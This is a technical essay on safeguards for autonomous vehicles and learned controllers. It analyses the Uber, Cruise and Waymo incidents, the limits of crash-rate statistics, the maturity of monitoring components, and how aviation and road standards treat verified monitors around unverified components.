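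The Volvo also had its own automatic emergency braking, an independent check with its own sensors. Uber disabled it whenever Uber's system was driving, partly because the two companies' radars could interfere with each other, and relied on a person instead. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how the pedestrian moved. Its factory system avoided the collision in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph (4.5 m/s) in the other three. Volvo ran these simulations itself, and they do not include the false alarms that the factory system might have added during months of testing.

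The operator was looking at a mobile phone. The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor assessment of safety risks and poor supervision of its operators among the contributing factors. After the crash, Uber removed the suppression period and arranged for Volvo's braking to stay on while Uber's system drove.

Uber had a problem with false alarms, which outnumber true ones when failures are rare. Delaying every alarm by a second made the system respond later to both real and imaginary hazards, without making it better at telling them apart. The only remaining protection was a human who had little to do for most of the drive.

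### Cruise's pull-over

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked hard but hit her and stopped on top of her. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 6 m at up to about 3.4 m/s before it stopped again.

The engineering firm Exponent, which Cruise hired to investigate, found that the software had wrongly classified the collision as a side impact. The car was designed to leave the traffic lane after a side impact. The system had also lost track of the pedestrian, although her legs were visible to a camera on the car's side. The car stopped the second time because the system detected a slipping wheel and attributed the slip to a fault in the car.

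Pulling over is usually safer than stopping in a lane, but in this case it caused further injury because the software chose it based on a wrong diagnosis. The fallback depended on accurate perception of the surroundings, and the unexpected collision with a person had just shown that the system's perception was unreliable. A more cautious rule would keep the car still after any collision until sensors or a remote operator had confirmed that nobody was underneath or beside it.

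In November 2023, Cruise moved towards that rule by recalling 950 cars to install software that keeps them stationary after more kinds of collision. Some cars will block a lane after a harmless bump, but that seems clearly better than a small chance of dragging a person. California had already suspended Cruise's driverless permits, partly because the state said that the company had not properly disclosed the pull-over. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

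In its recall filing, Cruise estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury might occur once in 10 million to 100 million miles. Even at the higher of those rates, a fleet that drove a million miles would have only about a 10% chance of encountering the problem, so road testing was very unlikely to reveal it. Engineers could have found it by asking what would happen if each of the fallback's assumptions were false.

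### Waymo's queue in the dark

The harm in San Francisco two years later came from cars that stopped and waited. On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of the city and turned off many of its traffic lights. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the cars sometimes requested a "confirmation check" before crossing, and the blackout caused a spike in these requests. Waymo says the backlog delayed some answers and added to congestion on already overwhelmed streets.

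A calculation with invented figures shows how quickly this can happen. The average number of people needed to answer requests is

people needed = cars × time per answer / time between requests.

If 800 cars each sent one request every ten minutes and each answer took 30 seconds, the requests would keep 800 × 0.5 / 10 = 40 people busy. On a normal day, if each car asked once every two hours, they would occupy only three or four people, so a company with ten on duty could reasonably think it had more than enough staff.

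If there are too few people, cars wait, and a waiting car does not send new requests. The queue therefore grows until the number of new requests matches the number of answers:

| People answering | Answers per minute | Average wait | Cars stopped at any moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 80 | none | 40 |
| 30 | 60 | 3.3 min | 230 |
| 20 | 40 | 10 min | 420 |
| 10 | 20 | 30 min | 610 |

With half the necessary staff, more than half the fleet is standing still. The table understates the delays because it is calculated as if requests arrived evenly. They come in bursts, so some cars would wait even with 40 people on duty. The table also leaves out the effect of stopped cars on other road users. A car that blocks a junction creates an unusual scene for the next robotaxi, which may then request help as well.

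In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar who studies automated driving, notes that some robotaxis in the pictures from that Saturday were blocking others. Clearing such a jam may require operators to free particular cars first, which is difficult if the system treats each request separately. Before Waymo published its account, Smith also speculated that the power cut might have disrupted wireless links, or that the cars might have rejected the advice they received. Waymo's explanation supports his third suggestion, that companies lack good methods for sorting and assigning requests when there are more than their staff can handle.

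Smith objects mainly to what a car does while it waits for an answer to its request. Under the SAE taxonomy, a level 4 system must reach a minimal risk condition without human help, whereas a level 3 system may rely on a person to take over. Smith says a car that pauses in a live lane, where a human driver would not, arguably belongs at level 3, and so has pushed for four years to add a minimum standard to the definition of a minimal risk condition. The argument is persuasive because the request itself may have been sensible, and a car that pulled to the kerb before making it could wait ten minutes without blocking a junction. In heavy traffic, however, the car might not find a space.

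Waymo eventually paused its service in the area, had the cars pull over and park, and brought them back to depots in waves. It said it had introduced the confirmation checks out of caution early in its deployment and was now adjusting them to the size of its fleet. It planned to send the cars information about regional power cuts so they could cross dark junctions "more decisively". Waymo also promised to revise its emergency plans and its training for police and firefighters.

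Sending fewer requests is an effective remedy. In the example, if each car asked every 20 minutes instead of every 10, 20 people could keep up, and the ten-minute wait would disappear. But this helps only with the kind of emergency the company has now thought of. An earthquake or an evacuation might cause every car to send a different kind of request at once. The fleet would then need a way to recognize that its helpers were overloaded, and a fallback that did not depend on them.

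The blackout also exposes a weakness in rules that weigh the harm of a stop for each car separately. Chow's rule assigns a fixed penalty to each rejection, which is reasonable for one shuttle on a campus. But in a crowded district, the hundredth car to stop does more harm than the first because it lengthens the queue and may block a street that an ambulance needs, so operators have to set the threshold for the whole fleet.

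### Waymo in closed freeway lanes

In 2026 Waymo had the opposite problem, when its cars drove into construction zones they should have stayed out of. Waymo reported the events to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road-safety regulator, in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). On 11 April, a Waymo car in Phoenix drove past a ramp closure sign into a planned freeway construction zone. Five similar events followed on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had added measures to help its cars identify closures.

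On 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes where construction was under way. *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (Barmann, 2026) includes a post by a passenger who described a car that went through cones, swerved around trucks and sped away from the police. Waymo again restricted freeway driving the next day, and in June it recalled 3,871 vehicles.

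According to the filing, the software failed to recognize the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. These causes call for different remedies. The first requires a monitor that can detect when the perception system is missing something. In the second, the car may have had the right information and still chosen the wrong action, so a better detector would not help.

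The June software addressed both causes and also made cars slow down when they detected a possible construction zone. Slowing down is a partial abstention that does not require a certain detection. With a reaction time of 0.3 s and braking at 5 m/s², a car needs about 93 m to stop from 29 m/s (65 mph) but only 27 m from 15 m/s, so at the lower speed it is much more likely to stop in time for a worker who steps out from behind a truck. Waymo began resuming freeway driving on 25 June, and Barmann reported at the end of July that its cars would return to Bay Area freeways within days.

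The problem came back in the autumn. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, cites the next recall documents, which list eight closed-lane incidents involving Waymo cars between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, reports that Waymo updated its software on 6 November to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes". Three days after that update, the cars in the last three incidents drove into lanes marked with cones.

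Accounts differ on when three cars entered a closure on Route 101. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, gives the date as 5 November, before the update. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, published on 17 November, puts it in the previous week, which fits the recall documents better. The order matters because an incident on 9 November means the new software had also failed to solve the problem.

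Another car tried to pass police officers on Interstate 280 during a traffic break. Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis Because They're Not Great At Dealing* that, in a traffic break, a patrol car weaves slowly across all the lanes with its lights on to hold back the vehicles behind it. Hogan had never heard of traffic breaks before moving to California, but slowed down on first meeting one because the officer's intention was obvious. No sign or lane marking indicates the rule, so a monitor that checks only written traffic rules has nothing to compare the car's behaviour with.

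California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways from 11 November, citing "an imminent hazard to public safety". The department told KQED that the incidents came after the restrictions and corrective actions that followed the events of 18 May. It will lift the order when Waymo shows that it has fixed the problem. According to Potter, Waymo must prove that its system can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. Waymo then stopped offering freeway service in all five areas where it had been available, including those outside California, but kept testing there with specialists behind the wheel.

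Waymo filed two recalls on 19 November, each covering 4,488 vehicles. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the closed-lane events involved no collisions or injuries. At the end of November, Waymo was still working on a permanent remedy and was keeping its cars off freeways. Keeping them off freeways restricts their operational design domain, and it is the only measure here that does not depend on recognizing a closed lane.

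The other recall concerned junctions where police direct traffic by hand. It followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer's directions, but something then blocked its view of the officer. Rivers describes the fault as a failure to stay stopped for hand signals. If so, the car moved again because it could no longer see the officer who had signalled it to stop. Waymo completed that update on 6 November.

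Two earlier recalls also involved cars that at least partly detected a hazard but did not respond for long enough or strongly enough. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) covers cars that stopped for a school bus but set off again while the bus's lights were flashing or its stop arm was out. These cars lacked a proper condition for resuming. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers cars on faster roads that detected a flooded lane and slowed down, but might not stop.

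Philip Koopman, a specialist in the safety of automated vehicles, wrote in *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes*, after the June recall, that three of the company's quick fixes had now failed. In the freeway case, he points out, Waymo took no apparent action immediately after the first event in April, and its measures after the next five did not prevent the seven in May. The autumn incidents strengthen his case that this is a pattern. So does a federal inquiry into Waymo's school-bus fix, since most of the violations under review happened after the company had installed it, according to Claims Journal.

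There is a case for Waymo's approach, because a quick restriction reduces danger while engineers look for the cause. The company also suspended freeway driving in May before any regulator ordered it to. Its mistake was lifting restrictions on evidence that turned out to be too weak. A fix that works for the recorded closures may fail when cones, signs and trucks are arranged differently, and the recorded incidents are a small sample of the arrangements a freeway crew can set up.

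### Too many stops and too few

Set side by side, the two episodes look like opposite errors in the same decision:

| | Blackout, December 2025 | Closed freeway lanes, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What the cars met | Traffic lights without power | Ramps and lanes closed with signs or cones |
| What they did | Sometimes stopped and asked for confirmation | Drove in, in some cases at speed |
| What failed | The supply of timely answers | Recognition of the closure, or its priority over other hazards |
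| Who bore the risk | Other road users and emergency services | Road workers, passengers and police |
| What Waymo changed | Fewer requests, and better emergency plans | Recognition, priorities and speed, and later a withdrawal from freeways |

Adjusting a single threshold for caution would not have solved either of Waymo's problems. In the blackout, the cars detected that the situation was unusual, and many of their requests may have been justified. Making the cars less cautious reduces the queue but accepts more risk at each dark junction. On the freeways, a car that had not recognized a closure had registered no uncertainty about it, so even a very cautious threshold might not have stopped the car.

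The episodes show why a company needs to measure both errors together. Waymo had an obvious reason to make its cars more decisive after the blackout and more hesitant after the freeway incidents. Nothing in the recall filings connects the first change to the later incursions, but a developer who reacts only to the latest incident could easily trade one kind of failure for the other without noticing.

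### What crash rates measure

Waymo's main evidence for its safety is its crash rate. According to company figures cited by Potter, over the miles Waymo's cars have driven without anyone behind the wheel, they have had 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer crashes that cause injuries than human-driven vehicles. Differences that large are unlikely to be due to luck, and they are the best reason to believe that the whole system, including its safeguards, is safer on average than the drivers it is compared with.

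A fair comparison of robotaxi and human crash rates must cover the same cities, road types and times of day. It is also more reliable for serious crashes than for minor ones, because robotaxis record every collision while many minor collisions involving human drivers go unreported. The human average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Crashing less often than that average improves public safety, but it does not show that a robotaxi handles a coned-off lane as well as an attentive person does.

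Fatal crashes are too rare for a firm comparison with human drivers. In December 2025 Waymo reported that its cars had driven more than 100 million miles without a driver. American drivers have slightly more than one death per 100 million miles. Even if a fleet drove 100 million miles without a death, the 95% upper confidence limit on its death rate would be about three per 100 million miles, by the 3/n rule for trials without a failure, so the fleet could be much safer than human drivers or more than twice as deadly.

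An average can also hide a dangerous situation that seldom occurs. In an invented example, one mile in 10,000 passes through a closed lane, where the crash risk is 100 times as high as elsewhere. This would raise the overall crash rate by only about 1%, which no fleet statistic would reveal. The closed-lane incidents would not have changed Waymo's crash rate because none of them ended in a collision. A crash rate also doesn't include the disruption caused by a blocked street.

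Cruise's history shows the risk of relying on such figures. Shortly before the October 2023 crash, the company reported that its cars had about 65% fewer collisions than human ride-hail drivers over the cars' first million driverless miles. Even if correct, that result gave almost no information about how a car would behave with a person trapped underneath it.

### Safeguards that worked without anyone noticing

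Incident reports describe occasions when something visibly went wrong, so they contain little evidence of safeguards working. If a Waymo car recognizes a closed ramp and takes the next exit, nobody files a report. The June recall filing lists 13 entries into construction zones but doesn't give the number of such zones the fleet encountered. The failure rate would be one in ten if the fleet had encountered 130 zones, and one in 10,000 if it had encountered 130,000. The reports therefore establish that the failure happened repeatedly, but not how often the safeguards prevented it.

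The figure of 7,000 dark signals is unusual because it counts successes, but it leaves out the number of requests, how long the cars waited, and how many of the crossings a person had to approve. Without those numbers, nobody outside the company can tell whether the checks prevented any collisions or only caused delay.

False alarms are just as hard for outsiders to detect. A car that brakes for a plastic bag will appear in a crash report only if another vehicle runs into it. Uber's engineers knew how often their system reacted to hazards that did not exist, so they suppressed braking, but the public learned about the problem only after someone had died.

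Companies could fill much of this gap from their own records. They could log every intervention, including those that ended uneventfully, and replay each in simulation without the safeguard to estimate what would have happened. These estimates would be less certain than those for Auto GCAS. A dive with an unconscious pilot has one likely outcome, but a pedestrian near a car might have stopped, run or stepped back, and the estimate depends on which of these the simulation assumes.

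## Which parts are established engineering practice, and which are new?

A component can reasonably be called established if a published standard describes it, certified or regulated products use it, and it has a service record, meaning ordinary use for long enough to show how it fails. Use in a different role does not count. For instance, post offices have long had machines that set aside mail with addresses they cannot read, but that experience gives little guidance on when a moving shuttle should stop.

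The table applies this test. The dates are approximate, because most of these ideas developed in several places.

| Component | Origin | Present use | Evidence it lacks | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watchdogs (timers that catch a stalled program) and limit checks | 1960s in computers, earlier in machinery | Cars, aircraft, factory robots | Little, for the simple faults they target | Established |
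| Geofences | 1990s | Drones, robotaxi service areas | Performance when the position estimate drifts | Established |
| Separation monitoring | 1950s light curtains, 2000s for robot arms | Factory robot cells | A record in public places, or with a neural network locating people | Established in factories |
| Switching to a backup controller | 1990s | F-16 fighters, some drones | A long civil record around a neural network | Established around pilots and conventional controllers |
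| Temporal-logic monitors | 1977 for the logic, about 2000 for run-time tools | Test flights and research vehicles | Alarm counts from routine service | Partly established |
| Reject option | 1957 | Mail sorting, document reading | A record in machines that must keep moving | Established for documents only |
| Barrier-function filters | 2000s, with the usual form from 2014 | Research robots and vehicles | A service record, and valid functions for complicated machines | Research |
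| Reachability filters | 1950s game theory, about 2000 for vehicle safety | Research vehicles, analysis before use | A service record, and exact results for large models | Research |
| Conformal thresholds | Late 1990s, about 2022 in robots | Research robots | Reliability under distribution shift and at very low error rates | Research |
| Out-of-distribution detectors | 1990s, about 2016 for deep networks | Research and prototypes | Proof that unfamiliar inputs predict errors in use | Research |
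| Failure detectors for robot models | About 2024 | Laboratory robots | Tests in which the alarm prevents the failure | Early research |
| Image-based learned filters | Early 2020s | Simulations, laboratory robots | Any guarantee on unfamiliar images | Early research |
| Language models as monitors | About 2023 | Simulations, small field trials | A firm limit on answer time, and reliable judgement | Early research |

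The established components all need only a few signals that engineers can check directly, such as a joint angle or a laser scanner's distance reading. If a camera network replaces the laser scanner, separation monitoring still uses the same formula, but its service record no longer applies. Age alone does not make a component established, since reachability analysis has roots in the 1950s but still has no service record as a filter for learned controllers.

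Temporal-logic monitors are a borderline case. Chip designers have had a standard temporal notation, IEEE 1850, since 2005, but they mainly use it to check designs before manufacture. NASA has flown such monitors on test aircraft, but the monitors still lack a record of routine service with counts of true alarms, false alarms and missed failures.

ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft, is similar to a reachability filter and is already in regulated use. It advises pilots using a table that engineers computed in advance by working backwards from collisions. It minimizes an average penalty, whereas a reachability filter guards against the worst case. Its use shows that regulators can accept safety logic produced by optimization, at least when the result is a fixed table that people can examine.

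### The aircraft standard for unverified components

ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269, 2021) is the standard that deals most directly with a verified monitor around an unverified component. ASTM, a standards organization, wrote it with drones in mind. The standard uses the term "complex function" for any part that was not developed under accepted aerospace practices. These parts include neural networks and ordinary products whose source code is unavailable.

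Four trusted parts surround the complex function. An input manager checks incoming data, a safety monitor looks for misbehaviour, a recovery function provides a safe alternative, and a switch selects which output reaches the aircraft. The standard also allows a person to fill a role in this design. In its appendix on ground collision avoidance, the pilot is the complex function, as with Auto GCAS.

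Designers must work out where this protection applies. If R₁, R₂ and so on are the sets of conditions in which each recovery function works, and M₁, M₂ and so on are the sets in which each monitor works, the covered conditions are

(R₁ ∪ R₂ ∪ …) ∩ (M₁ ∪ M₂ ∪ …).

At least one monitor and at least one recovery function must work. Suppose the shuttle's only monitor works in clear air at up to 12 m/s, and its only recovery function, full braking, works on any road without ice. The coverage is then limited to clear air, ice-free roads and speeds up to 12 m/s. The designer must ensure that the shuttle operates only under these conditions, so it also needs a dependable way to detect fog and ice.

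The formula alone can count a situation as covered when it is not. For example, it would count a monitor that detects only steering faults and a recovery function that corrects only excessive speed as covering a situation together, even though the recovery function cannot correct the faults the monitor detects. To exclude such cases, a separate requirement states that a suitable recovery function must exist whenever the monitor's threshold is passed.

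The standard distinguishes that threshold from the outer bounds that the system must never cross. For the shuttle at 10 m/s, the outer bound might be its 2 m of clearance and the threshold might be 15 m. The designer must set them far enough apart to allow for every delay, from detecting the problem to completing the recovery.

The standard recommends but does not require that designers choose a threshold with an acceptable false-alarm rate and prevent frequent switching, and it sets no number for either. A design could therefore meet every mandatory requirement and still stop too often to be useful. The standard also advises against using a monitor to excuse a badly designed complex function.

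The recovery function may use only data that the input manager has validated, so it cannot depend on the same unchecked camera network that caused the alarm.

The architecture moves the work of assurance from the neural network to the monitor and the recovery function. In *ASTM F3269*, an account of the revision by members of the working group, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues explain that these trusted parts need the same assurance level as the function they protect. If a steering error could destroy the aircraft, both must meet the strictest level. But they can be much simpler than the network, and developers can retrain the network with few changes to the approval.

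ASTM lists the 2021 edition as active. Following it does not certify an aircraft, because an aviation authority still has to accept the method for the particular design.

### EASA's narrower role for monitors

European guidance relies less on a monitor. In the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning, published in March 2024, EASA first asks developers for evidence about the network itself. They have to show that it learned from suitable data through a controlled process, which EASA calls learning assurance, and that people can understand its behaviour well enough for the task.

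Where developers cannot fully meet those objectives, they may add what EASA calls safety risk mitigation. The main example is monitoring the network's output in real time and handing over to a traditional backup system, and a more distant possibility is licensing an AI system. The need for mitigation grows with the importance of the function and the system's independence from people. The safety assessment may also require the backup to be independent of the network.

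Under EASA's approach, such a monitor can compensate only for gaps in learning assurance and explainability, not for a weak safety assessment or poor information security. ASTM, by contrast, presents run-time assurance as a possible alternative to design-time assurance. A developer who bought a network without any record of its training data might have a route under ASTM's F3269, but would start with a large gap in learning assurance under EASA's approach.

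EASA's position seems more cautious for perception. A monitor can limit a steering command regardless of how the network produced it, but it cannot easily limit the consequences when the network fails to detect a person. In that case, evidence about the training data may be one of the few protections available.

None of this is final regulation. EASA presents the concept paper as a first set of objectives, not definitive guidance, though it may refer to the paper in individual certification projects. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) explains that existing standards such as DO-178, for airborne software, assume that developers work from written requirements, not from data, so the agency needs new material.

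In November 2025, EASA published its first proposed specifications for trustworthy AI, NPA 2025-07 (EASA, 2026). According to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*, they cover systems that assist people or work with them, and networks that learn from fixed datasets. Learning by trial and error is left for a later extension.

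A draft third issue of the concept paper followed in June 2026. It adds learning by trial and error and "advanced automation", in which the human user may be absent (EASA, 2026). Any guidance for a learned controller that flies without supervision is therefore still only a draft.

EASA calls advanced automation Level 3, but its levels do not match the SAE levels for cars. When explaining EASA's Level 1, He and Schumann mistakenly use SAE's definition.

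### Standards and new rules for road vehicles

Road standards divide hazards by cause, and ISO 26262 (second edition, 2018) covers those that arise when a vehicle's electronics malfunction. It grades safety requirements from A to D, with D the strictest, and lets developers split a requirement between independent parts. A checker developed to level D can take on an entire level-D requirement, so the planner it checks needs only ordinary quality management. Developers must show that the checker can meet the requirement alone and that no single fault can make both parts fail.

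This resembles the ASTM architecture but leaves out an important kind of failure. A perception network may miss a pedestrian even when the computer and software are working as designed. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers such cases. It requires developers to look for conditions that trigger dangerous behaviour without a fault, reduce the risk from known ones, and argue that unknown ones are rare enough. Low sun on a wet road is a typical triggering condition. A monitor that detects it, or a rule that keeps the shuttle parked at those times, can count as a risk reduction.

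ISO/PAS 8800, issued in 2024, extends both standards to AI components and covers training data, evaluation and monitoring in use. It is a publicly available specification, which requires less agreement to publish than a full international standard.

UL 4600 (third edition, 2023) requires a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It lists the subjects that the argument must address but does not prescribe an architecture or a pass mark. SAE J3016, the taxonomy that defines the levels of driving automation, establishes whether a person or the system is responsible for the fallback. It contains no safety requirements, so it does not specify how well the fallback must work.

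| Document | Verified monitor around an unverified component | Monitor that is itself learned |
|---|---|---|
| ASTM F3269 | Accepted within the covered conditions | Must meet the assurance level of the function it protects |
| EASA concept paper, Issue 02 | Accepted for gaps in learning assurance and explainability | No easier route than for other learned components |
| ISO 26262 | Accepted if the checker is independent and sufficient alone | No method specific to learned components |
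| ISO 21448 | Can reduce the risk from known limitations | Developers must analyse its own limitations |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Can support the safety argument | Needs its own evidence as an AI component |
| UL 4600 | Acceptable if the safety case supports it | Acceptable if the safety case supports it |
| SAE J3016 | Not covered | Not covered |

In June 2026 a UN forum added international rules for fully automated driving, in two texts. UN Regulation 185 is for countries where an authority approves vehicles before sale, and the other text is for countries where manufacturers certify their own vehicles, such as the United States. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) summarizes the scope of Regulation 185 as passenger vehicles, goods vehicles and some light vehicles.

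The central test under the UN rules is whether the driving system poses an unreasonable risk. Manufacturers must address this with a safety case and a safety management system, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Xinhua's *UN official hails 1st global driverless vehicle rules, praises China's role* (2026) adds that auditors must examine the safety management and that vehicles must store data on automated driving. Sidley notes that the draft sets no single performance threshold. This approach could accommodate a verified monitor around an unverified planner, but the outcome depends on how well authorities can judge the manufacturer's argument.

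The first global rules for self-driving cars take effect in January 2027 (The Straits Times, *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN*, 2026). Major markets including China, the European Union and the United States have endorsed them, though national versions may go further. China is preparing mandatory standards with more detailed requirements for Levels 3 and 4 (Xinhua, *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems*, 2026). The draft was complete by late June and awaiting approval (王, *Erste globale Automatisierte-Fahrregelung verabschiedet*, 2026).

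These rules are too new to have a service record. *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), a statement from the international motoring federation FIA, describes them as the start of an evolving framework, not the "definitive validation of this technology".

### Certifying a monitor that is itself learned

If a second neural network monitors the first, somebody has to show that the second network works, which is the original problem again. This could take a lot of evidence. For example, aviation authorities expect catastrophic failures of large airliners to occur less than once in a billion flight hours. Suppose a network fails dangerously once in 10,000 hours and every failure that the monitor catches ends safely. To reach the target, the monitor can miss only one failure in 100,000. By the 3/n rule, showing this through testing alone takes about 300,000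 recorded failures without a miss, whereas experiments with robot failure detectors usually involve hundreds of runs.

For a conventional monitor, engineers can argue from the code and the logic as well as from tests. That does not make such a monitor correct, but it makes errors easier to find. He, Schumann and Yu, in *Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components*, give a rule for an aircraft taxiing along a runway. They intend it to raise an alarm when a large heading error persists. With e for the size of the heading error in degrees, the printed formula is

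G ((e > 10) U[0,9] (e ≤ 8)).

It requires the error to stay above 10° until it reaches 8° or less, within 9 seconds. A steady error of 9° breaks the rule at once, because it satisfies neither part. So does a smooth return from 11° to 8°, which passes through 9° on the way. The formula

G (e > 10 → F[0,9] (e ≤ 8))

expresses the intention better. A reviewer can find this mistake with a pencil, but no comparable method exists for finding a misplaced boundary among the millions of numbers in a neural network.

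A learned detector can still be useful if it can only make the system more cautious. An alarm could slow the shuttle, but the absence of one would not override the stopping-distance check. If the detector missed a failure, the shuttle would be no worse off than without it, provided the designers had not relaxed other safeguards because of it. False alarms would still slow the shuttle unnecessarily, and the extra braking could be dangerous.

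This arrangement still needs care under F3269, because the safety monitor may use only validated data. The input manager can easily check that a risk score lies between 0 and 1 and arrives on time, but these checks do not establish whether a score of 0.1 is correct. A designer who wanted a regulator to count the detector as protection would therefore need separate evidence of its accuracy.

Language models may be easier to certify as aids to engineers than as live monitors. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) propose that these models draft specifications, which other tools and people then check for consistency and against the system's requirements and observed behaviour. For example, a model could turn "slow down near people" into a temporal logic formula for an engineer to test on recorded trips, and it would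 not run while the shuttle was moving.

EASA takes a similar approach to software tools, suggesting in its conference paper that a tool may not need formal qualification if others fully and independently verify its output. Full verification is hard, because a formula can be consistent and still omit a danger that neither the model nor the engineer identified.

### Old parts under new names

A claim that a safety method is new may rest on its vocabulary. The same arrangement appears in three bodies of work under different terms:

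| Role | Simplex | ASTM F3269 | EASA concept paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| The part that nobody has fully verified | High-performance controller | Complex function | AI/ML constituent |
| The trusted replacement | High-assurance controller | Recovery function | Traditional backup system |
| The choice between them | Decision rule | Safety monitor and switch | Real-time monitoring of the output |

In the history given by Nagarajan and colleagues, a 1998 paper used the name Simplex, and a 2001 paper applied the idea to aerospace. Researchers at the US Air Force Research Laboratory called the approach run-time assurance in 2013. Work in 2015 extended it to several layers of control and several recovery functions, and the first edition of F3269 followed in 2017. The extensions were real advances, but someone who searched only for "run-time assurance" would miss the first fifteen years of work.

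Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues say that the run-time layer of their newer proposal, the Foundation Model Assurance Stack, uses a Simplex architecture. Their additions concern how the parts connect. For example, a perception network should report its uncertainty and the conditions under which its output is valid, and should be able to output "unknown". They list certification over a system's lifetime among the unsolved problems.

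Being the first to combine particular parts is weak evidence of novelty. The 13 components in the maturity table can form 78 pairs and 286 groups of three, so a developer can nearly always find a combination that nobody has published. A combination matters if it can do something that the parts could not do separately.

In the stronger papers, the new part is usually the link between established parts, and each new guarantee adds an assumption. Lindemann and colleagues calibrated a learned forecast, Dean and colleagues built a bound on perception error into a barrier filter, and Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone kept a fallback reachable before any alarm.

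Nearly all the parts of NASA's runway system were old, including a switch modelled on F3269. The system used statistical tests to set the monitor's rules. In the earlier version of the work, He and colleagues varied the permitted distance from the centreline. Almost no simulated runs succeeded with a limit of 30 feet, about half did with 40 feet, and all did with 50 feet. Starting to the left of the centreline was also safer than starting to the right, which nobody could have learned from the monitor's formulas.

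The later version can switch to a second neural network, which departs from F3269 because that network is not a trusted recovery function. He and Schumann reason that the monitor provides the missing assurance by confirming that the selected network performs safely. That would follow only if the monitor's rules caught every dangerous error, so the second network is better understood as a way to maintain performance than as a safety fallback.

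Parts with good records can also fail in combination. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* notes that individually verified components may rely on incompatible assumptions. Suppose engineers prove a braking controller safe for obstacle reports that are at most 0.1 s old, and separately verify that a perception system delivers them within 0.2 s. Both proofs are correct, but at 10 m/s the shuttle may be a metre closer to the obstacle than the controller allows for. The survey proposes six levels of trustworthiness, T0 to T5, that apply to a whole system in a stated environment. The levels are intended for comparison, not certification.

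### Questions for a claim of novelty

These questions help to separate a new method from a renamed one:

- **What is left when older terms replace the new ones?** If "a certified guardian supervises the AI pilot" becomes "a backup controller takes over from the main one", the idea dates from the 1990s. There may still be something new in how the guardian decides.
- **What can the developers prove or measure that they could not before?** A longer list of components is not an answer. A fallback that stays reachable while a slow model thinks is.
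- **Which assumption has gone, and which has only moved?** A filter with an error margin no longer assumes exact measurements, but it assumes a correct bound on their errors. That is progress if the bound is easier to establish.
- **What happens without the new link?** AESOP's tests included a controller that did not allow for the language model's delay. That controller's much lower success rate is good evidence that the link did the work.
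- **Did the nearest old method get a fair trial?** Researchers should tune both methods to the same error rate before they compare costs, as Ren and colleagues did for KnowNo. They should also include trivial rules, such as one that always raises an alarm.
- **Did the tests go beyond the conditions used for calibration, and did they count false alarms as well as missed failures?** A threshold that works on more data of the same kind has passed an easier test than most machines will face.
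- **If the claim is that the method is mature, where is the record?** A useful answer names the product and software version, the hours or miles in service, and how often the safeguard stepped in. "Deployed in the real world" could mean an afternoon in a car park.
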